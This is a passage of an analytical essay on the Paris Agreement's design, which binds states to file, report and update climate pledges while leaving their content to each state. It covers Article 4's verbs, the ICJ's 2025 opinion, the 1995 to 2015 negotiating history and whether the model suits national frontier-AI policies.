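# Binding procedures with self-chosen content: the Paris Agreement's legal design and its use for AI commitments

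## What the hybrid design is and the terms it uses

The Paris Agreement, a climate treaty that states adopted on 12 December 2015, requires each member to file a national climate pledge, report on it and replace it every five years. Each member decides what its pledge contains. Some writers on AI governance have proposed the same arrangement for the most capable AI systems, because they think governments unwilling to accept a common rule might still accept a duty to write and publish their own. Can a treaty bind states to have and publish an AI safety commitment while leaving them free to choose what it says? And would such a duty change what states do?

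A hybrid design is a legal arrangement in which filing, reporting, review and updating are obligatory, but each party (a state that has joined the treaty) chooses the content of its own pledge. The Paris Agreement already works this way for climate, and the general law of treaties does not limit the technique to greenhouse gases. It is much less clear whether the obligatory procedures have any effect on the pledges, and loose use of the word "binding" has made the public argument about this worse.

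### Treaties, and provisions that oblige nobody

Under the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty is a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law". A text called an "agreement" or a "protocol" is still a treaty if the states that made it meant international law to govern it. One good sign of that intention is a set of closing articles on how states ratify the text (formally accept it), when it enters into force and how a state may withdraw. The Paris Agreement has all of these. It took effect on 4 November 2016, after at least 55 states with at least 55 per cent of global emissions had joined.

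In the weeks before the Paris conference, senior politicians disagreed in public about whether the outcome would be a treaty. John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, said that it would "definitely not be a treaty". François Hollande, the French president, replied that without a legally binding deal there would be no accord, because nobody could verify the commitments. *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky 2015), a primer by an American international lawyer, suggests that Kerry may have meant "treaty" in the narrower American sense of an agreement that the President sends to the Senate for approval. Bodansky also considered Hollande's inference mistaken, since governments can monitor, report on and verify pledges that have no legal force.

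A treaty binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith, but not every sentence in it creates a duty. In the Paris Agreement, for example, the parties "recognize" that adapting to climate change is a global challenge, and it is hard to imagine how a party could violate that statement. The verb usually shows whether a sentence creates a duty. According to *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky 2016), a journal article with the same main title as the primer, "shall" generally marks an obligation, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, while "will" and "recognize" introduce statements of what the parties expect or believe.

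How binding a provision is depends on more than its verb. In her 2016 article *The 2015 Paris Agreement*, Rajamani, a lawyer who served on the UN's core drafting and advisory team at the conference, also considers where a provision stands in the text, whom it addresses, whether it sets any standard of behaviour, how precise it is and what oversight backs it. She sorts the provisions into hard obligations, soft obligations and "non-obligations", and warns that there is no clear line between them. Article 4, which sets out the duties on national pledges, uses several of the verbs within a few lines.

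"Binding" also does not mean "enforceable". Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former president of the American Society of International Law, called the Paris Agreement "essentially a statement of good intentions", partly because it carries no sanctions. Bodansky replies that she conflates legal force with enforcement. Many international agreements, perhaps most, provide for no court and little enforcement, but they are still law. States can also face sanctions without breaking any rule, as under the Pelly Amendment, an American statute that provides for trade sanctions against states that undermine international conservation programmes.

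Bodansky concedes that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to explain what makes a rule "binding", apart from courts and penalties, without circular reasoning. A rule binds when the officials who apply it regard compliance as required. That is a rather thin foundation, and a duty to publish an AI policy would rest on it too. If such a duty worked, it would be mostly because ministries regarded it as a duty and other governments could see who had published nothing.

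### Steps, outcomes and effort

A procedural duty requires a party to take a step, such as filing a plan or a report by a set date. A substantive commitment is about conduct or outcomes in the world, such as cutting emissions or not deploying a dangerous AI model. A self-set pledge is a substantive commitment with content that the party making it has chosen.

Many offices use a hybrid design for annual goals. Each employee must submit goals by January and discuss them with a manager in June, but the employee chooses the goals. An employee breaks a rule by submitting nothing, but not by setting unambitious goals or missing them, though either may make the June discussion uncomfortable.

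Lawyers also sort duties by what counts as a breach. An obligation of conduct requires a party to make proper efforts toward a goal, and missing the goal is not in itself a breach. A doctor who treats a patient competently has met this kind of duty even if the patient dies. An obligation of result requires a party to achieve a specified result, and the party is in breach if it doesn't achieve that result, however hard it tried. A courier who undertakes to deliver a parcel and loses it has breached this kind of duty.

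Due diligence is the standard of care by which courts judge whether a party has met an obligation of conduct. The care required depends on the situation. Driving at 80 kilometres an hour may show proper care on a dry, empty road but does not in thick fog.

The International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, distinguished obligations of conduct from obligations of result in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, which the UN General Assembly had requested. A state breaches an obligation of conduct if it fails to use all the means it has to reach the objective, but not if it uses them all and the objective is still missed. It breaches an obligation of result if the result doesn't come about. Both are legally binding, and a breach of either can make the state responsible. The Court added that the line between them is not necessarily strict.

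A filing duty is procedural, and it is normally an obligation of result as well, because the required result is the document itself. The Court took this view of several duties, including the duty to publish national inventories of emissions, in the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which states later made the Paris Agreement. Rajamani, however, calls the Paris duties to prepare and communicate a pledge obligations of conduct. She is contrasting them with a duty to hit the target, so most of the apparent disagreement is about which result is meant. The Court's usage is more convenient for a study of filing duties, because anyone can establish that a state has filed nothing, whereas showing that a state made too little effort takes evidence and argument.

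One remark in the opinion suggests that states may not be entirely free to choose the content of their pledges. The 1992 convention requires developed states to adopt national policies on climate change, and the Court said that a state doesn't meet this duty by adopting a policy as "a mere formality". The policy must be able to achieve the required goal. If that reasoning also applies to self-set pledges, a state that files an empty pledge might breach a duty that seems to require only filing.

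### The Paris cycle

A nationally determined contribution (NDC) is the climate pledge that each party to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* must file every five years. A secretariat records the NDCs in a public registry. Parties report every two years on their emissions and progress, and technical experts and then other parties review the reports. Every five years, beginning in 2023, the parties together take stock of how far their combined efforts fall short of the treaty's goals. The next NDCs should draw on that exercise. Each party's new NDC should also go further than its last one, an expectation called progression.

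The treaty gives little detail. The parties supplied most of it in the Paris Rulebook, a set of decisions, mostly from 2018, on how states are to carry out their treaty duties. The Rulebook contains minimum-content rules, which are binding rules on what information or elements a self-set pledge must include. Under the reporting rules, a party similarly chooses the indicators it uses to track its own progress but must disclose which ones it chose. The twelve-member Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee (PAICC, or "the compliance committee") follows up on missing filings but may not judge the content of a pledge.

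### Three ways to design a pledge

The Paris Agreement followed two very different climate instruments. In *Paris Agreement* (2021), an introductory note for a United Nations law library, Bodansky calls the agreement a "Goldilocks" solution between them.

| | Kyoto Protocol (1997): negotiated binding targets | Copenhagen Accord (2009): voluntary pledges | Paris Agreement (2015): hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
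| Legal form | Treaty | Political agreement | Treaty |
| Who chooses the content | All parties, in negotiation | Each state | Each state |
| Must a state achieve its target? | Yes | No | No |
| Duties to file and report | Binding and detailed, with an enforcement branch | None in law | Binding on all parties, with lighter rules for some poorer states |
| Who takes on targets or pledges | 37 developed and formerly communist states, and the European Union | Developed and developing states that choose to | Over 190 parties |

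The Kyoto Protocol, reproduced on the Dutch government's legislation site Overheid.nl, requires the listed states to "ensure" that their emissions stay within assigned amounts, which is the language of an obligation of result. From 2008 to 2012, those states had to cut emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels. They accounted for only about a quarter of world emissions when the protocol came into force, and few were willing to take on a second round of targets. The Copenhagen Accord drew in many more states, but some of their pledges were so vague that other governments couldn't tell what those states had promised.

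The case for the hybrid design starts from the observation that binding law is only one thing that makes an agreement effective. In his 2015 primer, Bodansky says effectiveness also depends on how ambitious the commitments are, how many states take part and how far those states comply. He finds it plausible that making the content of pledges binding might improve compliance, but notes that nobody has demonstrated this empirically. Binding content may also keep states out, or lead them to promise less so that they can be sure of complying. If those losses are larger than the gain in compliance, the stricter treaty does less good.

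The hybrid design therefore rests on the assumption that publicity can partly replace legal force. The World Resources Institute's *Form AND Function*, a commentary from an environmental research organisation that favours the Paris approach, likens binding agreements to credit rating agencies. A state that breaks its promises may face no visible penalty, but it loses standing and trust, which can hurt it in other negotiations. The Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, an essay updated in February 2025, reports the more sceptical view that states can offer weak pledges and leave the effort to others, and that a government that has itself fallen short has good reason not to criticise other governments.

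This objection applies to the mechanism itself, because publishing more reports won't help much if governments won't criticise each other. In a mostly admiring 2021 note, Bodansky acknowledges that the first round of NDCs didn't put the world on a path to keeping warming well below 2°C. He also says the outcome depends on whether the five-year cycle raises ambition, which we can't determine through legal analysis.

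### What an AI version would look like

An AI treaty on this pattern would oblige each party to write, publish and periodically replace a national frontier-AI policy setting out how it manages severe risks from the most capable AI systems. The treaty would fix the dates and set up a public register. It might also list headings that every policy must cover, such as which systems the policy applies to and what the government does when testing finds a dangerous capability. Each state would decide what to write under the headings. One government might license developers, while another might rely on developers' own safety frameworks, documents in which an AI developer states the risks it tests for, its thresholds and its safeguards. A government could even write that it plans no rules at all, and it would arguably have complied unless the treaty set minimum content. Some designs therefore add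 a binding floor, a small set of substantive rules that bind every party whatever its own policy says.

The Paris model may not work well for AI. The Harvard International Review essay notes that most experts who compare climate and AI recommend a scientific monitoring body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rather than a treaty, and that rivalry between the United States and China may make both less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on emissions. Tonnes of carbon dioxide can also be added up and compared across countries, however imperfectly, but there is no obvious equivalent unit for national AI policies written in prose.

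Different kinds of evidence answer different parts of the question. The text of the Paris Agreement establishes what states are legally required to do, but not whether they do it. Drafting history shows which alternatives negotiators considered and rejected, although what climate diplomats could accept in 2015 is only weak evidence of what governments would accept for AI. Court rulings test whether states' freedom to choose the content of their pledges has legal limits. Filing records are the most direct check on the procedural half of the design, since they show who filed, how late, and whether new pledges exceed old ones. They can't show what the same states would have done without the treaty.

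Comparison with other treaties that require national plans is some help here, because those treaties differ in how much content they prescribe. Game-theoretic models and laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of pledging and review, which no real treaty allows, but they use equations or paid volunteers in place of governments. The laws that already require AI developers to write their own safety frameworks are closest in subject, but they apply to companies that a state can fine, and a treaty among states would have no comparable authority to enforce it.

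## Which duties in the Paris Agreement bind and which do not

Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, which deals with cutting emissions, has nineteen numbered paragraphs. In *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations* (2026), Rajamani finds "shall" in eleven of them, "should" in three, "may" in two, "can" in one and "will" in three, one of which also contains "shall". Ten years earlier, Bodansky treated the same eleven "shall" paragraphs as mandatory.

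Eleven of the nineteen paragraphs in Article 4 use "shall", but most of them have little to do with a state's duties on its own pledge. Under Article 4.5 developing countries "shall" receive support, but the paragraph does not name who must give it. Article 4.10 is an instruction to the parties' regular meeting, and 4.12 concerns the public registry. Articles 4.16 to 4.18 apply only to states that have agreed to act jointly, as the members of the European Union do. Article 4.15 requires all parties to consider the countries most affected by other states' climate measures, but it does not concern filing. The other four, Articles 4.2, 4.8, 4.9 and 4.13, together with Article 13.7 on transparency, contain nearly all of the compulsory part of the hybrid design.

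### The clauses and their verbs

| Clause | Verb | Who owes it | Procedural or substantive | Conduct or result | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2, first sentence: prepare, communicate and maintain NDCs | shall | Each party | Procedural | Result | Having no NDC on file |
| 4.2, second sentence: pursue domestic measures aimed at the NDC's objectives | shall | "Parties"; lawyers dispute whether each owes it separately | Substantive | Conduct | Making no proper effort |
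| 4.3: go further with each NDC and show the highest possible ambition | will | Each party, as an expectation | Substantive | Neither, if it is only an expectation | Nothing, on Rajamani's reading; the International Court of Justice disagreed in 2025 |
| 4.4: take on economy-wide targets | should | Developed parties; a looser version for developing ones | Substantive | Neither | Nothing |
| 4.8: supply the information that makes an NDC clear | shall | All parties | Procedural | Result | Filing an NDC without that information |
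| 4.9: file a new NDC every five years | shall | Each party | Procedural | Result | Missing a round |
| 4.13: account for the NDC | shall | "Parties", which Bodansky reads as each party | Procedural | Result | Giving no account, or ignoring the agreed accounting rules |
| 13.7: report emissions and progress regularly | shall | Each party | Procedural | Result | Failing to report |

The Paris Agreement does not itself distinguish duties of conduct from duties of result. The Court drew that distinction for Articles 4.2, 4.9 and 4.13. By the same test, Articles 4.8 and 13.7 impose duties of result, because a party either provides the required information or does not.

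The first sentence of Article 4.2 is the firmest in the article. It requires each party to "prepare, communicate and maintain" successive NDCs, which *Nationally Determined Contributions Post-Global Stocktake* (Minnerop 2025) treats as three related but separate acts. A government that filed a pledge and later withdrew it without a replacement would have done the first two but failed to "maintain" an NDC. The sentence also describes the NDC as one that the party "intends to achieve", but this doesn't add a duty to achieve it. A government that filed a target it had already decided to ignore would perhaps not have filed a real NDC, but that decision would be hard to prove.

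The second sentence of Article 4.2 has been harder to interpret. It provides that parties shall pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving the objectives" of their NDCs. Bodansky gives four reasons why this doesn't oblige a state to carry out its NDC. The verb is "pursue", which is weaker than "implement". The 1992 climate convention used similar wording, including "aim", and lawyers generally think that wording created no obligation. The subject is "Parties" rather than "each Party", so the duty may fall on all of them together. And the aim is to achieve the NDCs' "objectives", which are vaguer than their content.

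The argument from the plural is the weakest of these. Bodansky reads "Parties" in Article 4.13 as a duty on each state, and he admits that the treaty does not use the plural consistently. The remaining arguments are good reasons to deny that a state must hit its target, but they give little reason to think it may do nothing, and Bodansky doesn't use them that way. On his account, the first half of the sentence repeats a duty to pursue domestic measures that states already had under the 1992 convention.

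Under Article 4.3, each successive NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the last one. Rajamani compares this with the two other places where Article 4 uses "will": peaking of emissions "will take longer" in developing countries, and greater support "will allow for higher ambition". Both are plainly predictions, and where the negotiators wanted a duty they wrote "shall". She concludes that 4.3 is also a prediction, though one that creates a strong expectation, so a state that filed a weaker pledge would fall short of what other parties expect but would not breach the treaty. The International Court of Justice read "will" as prescriptive in its advisory opinion. Rajamani finds that sentiment appealing but the reasoning less convincing. She had been external counsel in the case for Vanuatu, the Pacific island state that led the campaign for the opinion, and there is some reason to trust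 her conclusion because it is less favourable to her client's cause than the Court's.

Bodansky includes progression in a list of things that the agreement "requires" of each party, although "will" marks an expectation in his own scheme. He probably merged Article 4.3, on progression, with the filing duty in Article 4.9. If a specialist can merge the two, ministries can too.

Under Article 4.4, developed states "should" take on absolute targets for their whole economies and developing states "should" keep strengthening their efforts. These are recommendations, so a state that does not follow them is not in breach. The part on developed states read "shall" until a correction on the last day of the conference.

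Three of the filing clauses, Articles 4.8, 4.9 and 4.13, also give legal force to some decisions by the parties' meetings. Such decisions normally have none, but these clauses require parties to act in accordance with them, so a decision on those subjects binds if its own wording is mandatory. For example, the Paris conference decided that parties "shall" submit their future NDCs nine to twelve months before the relevant annual conference, and Article 4.9 makes that a legal deadline. By contrast, Article 13.7 requires parties to report "regularly" without setting an interval. The two-year interval comes from a decision that Bodansky thought was not binding in itself, though it is good evidence of what the parties meant by the word.

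Article 4.8 imposes the weakest of the filing duties. The decisions under it oblige states to supply the listed information only "as applicable" to their NDCs, and Rajamani (2024), in *Interpreting the Paris Agreement in its Normative Environment*, points out that each state decides what is applicable. A government that chooses an unusual kind of pledge therefore also determines much of what it has to explain.

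### Three states

Suppose three states owe a new NDC in the same year. State A files on time and pledges to cut emissions by 40 per cent in ten years. It passes a carbon tax and stricter building standards, enforces both, and cuts emissions by 31 per cent. State B files nothing. State C files the same pledge as State A but adopts no measures.

State A has not breached Article 4. It filed its NDC and made proper efforts, and the treaty does not require it to reach its target. It must still report the shortfall, because Articles 4.13 and 13.7 require it to account for its NDC and to provide the information needed to track progress. If State A had passed the tax but never collected it, whether it had made a proper effort would be a question of due diligence, on which lawyers could reasonably disagree.

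State B has breached Article 4.9 and the first sentence of Article 4.2 by not filing an NDC, whatever its reasons. It would be in breach even if its emissions had halved. It must still report its emissions under Article 13.7. But without an NDC, it has nothing to explain or account for, so it escapes some of the duties that State A must perform.

State C has met its filing duties but, on the reading that the Court and Rajamani share, has breached the second sentence of Article 4.2, since doing nothing is not an effort. It could use Bodansky's point about the plural to argue that the duty rests on the parties collectively, but that defence would not help much, because the 1992 convention requires domestic measures anyway. State C is protected mainly by the limits on the treaty's institutions. The technical reviewers may not assess whether a party's domestic actions are adequate, and the compliance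 committee has no say over content either. Only a court, or other governments acting on their own account, could say that State C was in breach.

A government could publish a good national policy on frontier AI and then not act on it. The second sentence of Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement contains a weak rule against doing this with climate plans. An AI treaty that copied only the duty to file a plan would have no such rule.

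### The common reading before 2025

Most specialists would have agreed about State A well before the Court gave its opinion. In 2024 Rajamani took the same view as Bodansky had in 2016, and called the duty to file the central obligation on emissions. In her view, the word "contribution" refers to something a state offers voluntarily, and the treaty prescribes no features that a contribution must have. For a fuller discussion of the provisions' legal character, she refers to Bodansky's article and to a 2017 chapter by Ralph Bodle and Sebastian Oberthür in a commentary on the agreement.

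These lawyers' shared view carries a little less weight because they belong to a small circle. Bodansky and Rajamani wrote a textbook on climate law with Jutta Brunnée, and Bodansky and Brunnée both commented on a draft of Rajamani's 2026 article. But the Paris Agreement's text supports them on the main point, because it contains no sentence in which a party "shall achieve" anything it has pledged.

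Bodansky mainly sought to show how little the duty to pursue measures required, while Rajamani treated it as a real obligation of conduct and asked how much care it required. She argued that one could not answer this from the text alone, but had to read it together with human rights treaties, the customary duty to prevent harm to other states and the best available science. This reading would raise the standard of due diligence, though she conceded that even the strengthened duties might not be enough to resolve the climate crisis.

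### Whether a pledge can bind by itself

All this assumes that the treaty is the only source of State A's duties. Some lawyers think that the pledge is another.

International law allows a state to bind itself by its word. A Norwegian foreign minister once assured Denmark that its plans for sovereignty over the whole of Greenland would meet with "no difficulties" on Norway's part, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to that assurance. In the Nuclear Tests cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held France to its statements that it would end atmospheric testing in the Pacific. The statements were binding because France had made them publicly and with the intention of being bound, and no other state had to accept them or give anything in return.

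Benoit Mayer applied this idea to climate pledges in 2018, arguing for their "double-bindingness". As Minnerop presents it, an NDC has legal force once through Article 4.2 and a second time because governments regularly adopt their NDCs intending to achieve them. She thinks nobody had fully argued the case, and to complete it she proposes a new category, the "prescribed qualified unilateral act". An NDC is unilateral because one state writes it, prescribed because the treaty requires every party to file one, and qualified because the treaty's rules, above all the five-yearly stocktake of collective progress, increasingly limit what the state may put in it.

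Minnerop bases her argument on intention and reliance. A state that ratified the Paris Agreement accepted a legal duty to file an NDC, and in her view it may choose the NDC's content but not its legal form. The public registry lets other governments see the pledge and rely on it, and the principle of good faith protects their reliance. She adds that many NDCs separate what the state will do regardless from what it will do only with outside help. In 2022 and 2023, 82 per cent of parties had NDCs that were at least partly unconditional, and she takes the separation as a sign that governments are serious about the unconditional part.

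If Minnerop is right, State A may be in breach after all, depending on how firmly it worded its NDC. She accepts that some pledges are too ambiguous to create any concrete obligation.

The usual reply is that negotiators chose "contribution" over "commitment" and left out any duty to achieve the target. Minnerop answers that the history of the negotiations is only a supplementary guide to a treaty's meaning, and that a 2013 decision had called for contributions "without prejudice" to their legal nature. She concludes that the question was open and that nothing in Article 4.2 closes it. This seems correct, but a binding declaration requires an intention to be bound, and the absence of a prohibition is not evidence of that intention. A government that joined a treaty partly because it contained no duty to achieve targets is unlikely to have assumed that duty by filing the contribution the treaty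 requires. Courts must also, in the words of the International Court, "proceed with great caution" when they determine the legal scope of a unilateral act.

It is consistent to accept that the rules on accounting for an NDC bind while the NDC itself does not, although Minnerop also finds this contradictory. A listed company must report its results accurately under binding rules, but it breaks none of them by missing its own forecast.

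Her reading of the plural "Parties" is hardly more convincing. She argues, against Bodansky, that the plural expresses an intention all the parties share, and she cites a 1995 dissent by Judge Schwebel on the phrase "the intention of the parties". But Schwebel was explaining how to interpret a treaty, which doesn't establish which state owes a particular duty under it.

The boldest step in Minnerop's argument starts from the 2023 stocktake, which found that existing NDCs together fell short of the treaty's goals. She infers a legal presumption that every NDC is inadequate, so each state must either rebut the presumption or file a better NDC. That doesn't follow, because the total can fall short even if some NDCs are ambitious enough. The presumption also fits badly with the stocktake's rules, which exclude any focus on individual parties.

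The unilateral-declaration argument is therefore best treated as a minority view that might succeed for a particular NDC if the state had clearly undertaken to deliver it. It makes no difference for State B, which has filed nothing and so declared nothing, and is already in breach of the duty to file. The clauses are enough to establish that breach, but not how many governments are in the same position or whether any of them would have filed sooner had the verb been "should".

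## How negotiators arrived at the split, 1995 to 2015

Governments tried binding targets, then voluntary pledges, and then a binding duty to submit a pledge whose content each state chooses. This history is good evidence of what states will accept, although most accounts come from people close to one delegation or another. Bodansky, who has written the fullest account, was the US State Department's climate change coordinator from 1999 to 2001.

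### Targets for a few states, then pledges from many

The 1992 climate convention set a soft target for developed states to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Bodansky writes that the target's legal character was perhaps the hardest issue in the convention's negotiations. At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties decided to negotiate numerical limits for developed states and to ask nothing new of developing ones. They could have settled instead for pledge and review, in which each state sets its own target and the others only examine it.

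In the Berlin decision, the parties took the choice of numerical targets away from individual states but did not settle whether the targets would bind. A year later, in Geneva, a large majority of them called for legally binding targets. Who chooses the content of a commitment and whether that content binds were therefore separate questions from the beginning. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the parties adopted targets that were both collectively negotiated and legally binding.

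The United States stayed out of Kyoto, partly because its targets were binding and the Senate would not have consented to them. In 2005 governments opened two sets of talks, one on a second round of Kyoto targets and one on longer-term cooperation under the 1992 convention. Few states were willing to accept new Kyoto targets, so the talks on longer-term cooperation became the main effort to cover more of the world's emissions. Many hoped these talks would produce a treaty at Copenhagen in 2009, but they produced a political accord instead. Raman and Chiew's *Paris Agreement adopted after last minute 'technical corrections'* recalls that the Danish hosts had first tried to impose a deal that a few countries had struck behind closed doors. Raman and Chiew were reporting for the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation that sides with developing countries.

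A year later, in Cancún, the parties wrote much the same arrangement into a formal conference decision. This time many of them celebrated it, although the pledges were no more binding than before. Governments had lowered their expectations, and the text had now gone through the ordinary UN process.

### An ambiguous mandate and a proposal from New Zealand

The talks that led to Paris began in Durban in 2011 with another dispute about legal form. The European Union, small island states, the least developed countries and the United States all wanted a new legal agreement, while India insisted on keeping open the option of a conference decision. The conference ran more than 36 hours over time and ended by calling for "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force", applicable to all parties. The first two options were treaties, but the third had no settled meaning.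 The EU could take it to mean a treaty, while India could argue that national measures with legal force at home would satisfy it. The Durban decision also left the substance of the agreement open and did not mention the convention's lists of developed and developing states.

In Warsaw in 2013 the parties called for nationally determined "contributions" rather than "commitments" and expressly left their legal character open. New Zealand came close to the eventual design in a 2014 submission. According to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which reports on UN negotiations, states would submit their commitments on a common template, and these would go into national schedules outside the legally binding agreement. The agreement itself would contain the legal obligations, including one on all parties to increase their ambition over time. That obligation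 went further than states accepted at Paris, where they agreed only that progression "will" happen.

The resemblance does not prove that New Zealand's paper shaped the outcome, since the Warsaw decision had already left the legal force of contributions uncertain. Bodansky's chapter *Legally binding versus non-legally binding instruments*, written before the Paris conference, also described the possibility that states might have to maintain, report on and update their pledges but not achieve them. It did not attribute the idea to any country.

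At an informal meeting of legal experts in Switzerland in February 2015, which Bodansky helped to organise, almost everyone agreed that only a treaty would satisfy the Durban mandate. By then the dispute had moved from whether the agreement should be a treaty to which verbs the treaty should use.

### Who wanted what at Paris

The European Union wanted to be able to call the pledges legally binding. It expected that officials would take a legal duty more seriously, that a breach would do more damage to a government's reputation, and that domestic campaigners could use the law. Small island states had long joined it in pressing for a legally binding agreement. A duty to "achieve" the pledges would have given them the same status as Kyoto's targets, a status that the United States, China and India had all rejected, so the EU asked instead for a duty to "implement" them, which is an obligation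 of conduct.

The United States saw too little difference between the two verbs. Its negotiators argued that a duty to implement might keep some states out and lead others to pledge less. But they supported the EU on strong procedural duties.

The American position also had a domestic cause. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and some other agreements need majorities in both houses of Congress. The Obama administration could expect neither. According to Bodansky, the President could accept an international duty on his own authority if it was procedural, if it repeated something the Senate had approved in the 1992 convention, or if it matched existing American law. *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord* (Lederman, 2015) quotes an October 2015 letter in which the State Department assured Bob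 Corker, chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, that it was not seeking "legally binding emissions targets". A month later, according to Fortune (2015), Kerry ruled out "legally binding reduction targets like Kyoto".

The adopted treaty fits these limits closely. Even its requirement that developed states finance poorer ones only continues an obligation in the 1992 convention. An AI treaty would have no parent convention, so a president joining it on their own authority would have to rely on the procedural character of its duties or on existing American law. Joining this way also makes it easier for the next president to leave, as the later American withdrawals from Paris showed.

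The evidence on China and India is thinner. Both refused Kyoto-style targets, and setting their own targets spared them a negotiation over their numbers. But their public statements focus more on fairness between rich and poor states than on legal form. In a submission summarised by IISD (2014), the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a bloc that included India and several oil producers, asked for equity to be central to the agreement. They also wanted rich countries to match any action by developing countries with new finance and technology.

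The parties were still far apart in the last week. The UNFCCC's *Draft Paris Outcome* (2015), dated 9 December, contained rival wordings in brackets. The next day, the UNFCCC (2015) issued a second version with most of the brackets on pledges removed.

| Clause | Draft of 9 December | Draft of 10 December | Adopted on 12 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic measures (now 4.2) | Rival verbs, including "implement", "achieve" and "carry out" | Each party "shall pursue domestic measures" to achieve its pledge | "Parties" shall pursue measures "with the aim of achieving the objectives" of their pledges |
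| Progression (now 4.3) | "shall", "should" or "will" | "should" | "will" |
| Economy-wide targets for developed states (now 4.4) | "shall" in one option, "should" in the other | "should" | "should", after a version with "shall" earlier that day |
| Where the pledges are kept | An online registry or an annex to the treaty | A public registry | A public registry |

The first row gives some support to Bodansky's argument that the duty to pursue domestic measures falls on the parties collectively. On 10 December, a single sentence with "each Party" as its subject contained both the duty to file and the duty to pursue measures. The sentence was then divided, and the duty to pursue measures was given a plural subject. That may have been deliberate, but drafters also divide sentences for style. The second row is harder to interpret. Negotiators had the option of "shall" and did not use it, which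 favours Rajamani's view that progression is an expectation, but they also dropped the plain recommendation.

### "Shall" and "should" on the last afternoon

The French presidency of the conference circulated what it called the final draft at about 1.30 p.m. on Saturday 12 December. Its Article 4.4 provided that developed states "shall continue taking the lead" by undertaking absolute emission targets for their whole economies, while developing states "should" keep enhancing their efforts.

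*How the world solved the 'shall' crisis* (Friedman 2015) reports that American officials had two objections to the sentence. It restored the sharp legal division between rich and poor countries that they had worked to remove. It also made targets binding for developed states, which would have sent the agreement to a Republican-led Senate. Kerry told the French that the United States could not support the agreement unless "shall" was changed.

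The French reportedly feared that reopening the text for one country would invite amendments from others, including India, which was seeking changes. The closing session was planned for 3.45 p.m. but began at about 7.15. During the delay, Kerry conferred on the floor with Xie Zhenhua, the chief Chinese negotiator, and EU delegates asked the Like-Minded group to accept "should". Gurdial Singh Nijar, the group's spokesman, told Raman and Chiew that "shall" was its "super-red line" and that the Americans ought to raise their objection openly. The Americans did not have to, because the presidency treated the word as a typographical mistake and the secretariat read out the change in a list of minor corrections. Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who chaired the session, declared the agreement adopted at 7.26. Nicaragua's delegate had his flag up to speak, but Fabius called on him only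 after the adoption.

The "shall" is less clearly a mistake than the American account suggests. Todd Stern, the chief US negotiator, was wrong to say that the word "had never been in play at all", because one of the two options in the draft of 9 December used "shall" for developed states' targets. That option was gone by the next day, so a drafter may have put the old wording back by accident, and Bodansky accepts that explanation. But Nijar says that the presidency read the "shall" version aloud to his group on the Saturday morning and that the group agreed to the text on that basis. Quartz's *A single word almost wrecked the landmark Paris climate-change agreement* quotes the lead envoy of the Democratic Republic of Congo as saying of the official explanation that "nobody's buying that."

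The change from "shall" to "should" in Article 4.4 came before adoption. The UNFCCC's *Editorial corrections to the text of the Paris Agreement*, which lists the errors the secretariat corrected afterwards, has no entry for Article 4.4, so no state can claim that it adopted "shall" and that the word was changed later.

### Whether the split bought universal participation

Bodansky credits the hybrid form with the agreement's "virtually universal acceptance", and considerable evidence supports him. The United States rejected binding targets, and few states accepted them for a second round. Many more states joined when pledges were voluntary, and Kerry threatened to walk away from Paris over one verb in a clause on targets.

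The comparison between Kyoto and Copenhagen is weaker than it looks because Copenhagen both asked every country for a pledge and made the pledges non-binding. Kyoto set no targets for developing states, so its short list of bound countries does not show that the others refused. A soft legal form was also not enough by itself to make negotiations succeed. The Copenhagen Accord was less legally demanding than the Paris Agreement, and the conference still ended badly.

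Nijar's account also suggests that many states would have accepted more binding law than they got. He reports that China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, had both agreed to the text with "shall" in it. The duty would not have fallen on them, so agreeing committed them to little. The refusal that mattered was American, and Fabius accommodated it, then gavelled the agreement through without stopping for Nicaragua. The episode therefore shows what it took to include the United States, which is a narrower finding than what it takes to include everyone. The narrower finding may be more useful for frontier AI, which a few countries dominate.

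The other explanations concern what else states received. IISD (2015) reported that on 10 December Fabius named differentiation (how duties should differ between rich and poor states), finance and ambition as the most complex open issues. Legal form was not on his list. National determination made differentiation easier to settle, because each state could set its own share of the effort in its pledge. But a treaty can let states choose their pledges and still oblige them to carry those pledges out, which is roughly what the EU proposed. There is evidence that China, India and most of the developing world insisted on choosing the content of their pledges. The evidence that states also insisted on having no duty to deliver them mainly concerns the United States, with support from China and India against anything like Kyoto's targets.

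As part of the deal, the conference also extended through 2025 the developed countries' collective goal of mobilising 100 billion dollars a year for poorer countries. It gave loss and damage from climate change its own article, in exchange for a clause, sought by the United States, that excluded liability. South Africa's minister still complained that developing countries had taken on new legal obligations without firm commitments of support, so at least one government saw procedural duties as a burden.

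Circumstances were also favourable. The United States and China had made a joint climate announcement in November 2014, and French leaders had visited more than 140 countries before the conference. Nobody can test what would have happened without these advantages. The evidence fits Bodansky's account about as well as it fits one in which the split was necessary for American membership and only helpful for other countries.

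Even a firm answer would concern only what governments were willing to sign. By the time the Paris conference opened, more than 180 states had submitted national contributions, though no treaty required them to and nobody knew whether the contents would be binding. The duty to file therefore can't explain the first pledges, and any effect it has had would appear only in later ones.

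## Rules on what a climate pledge must contain

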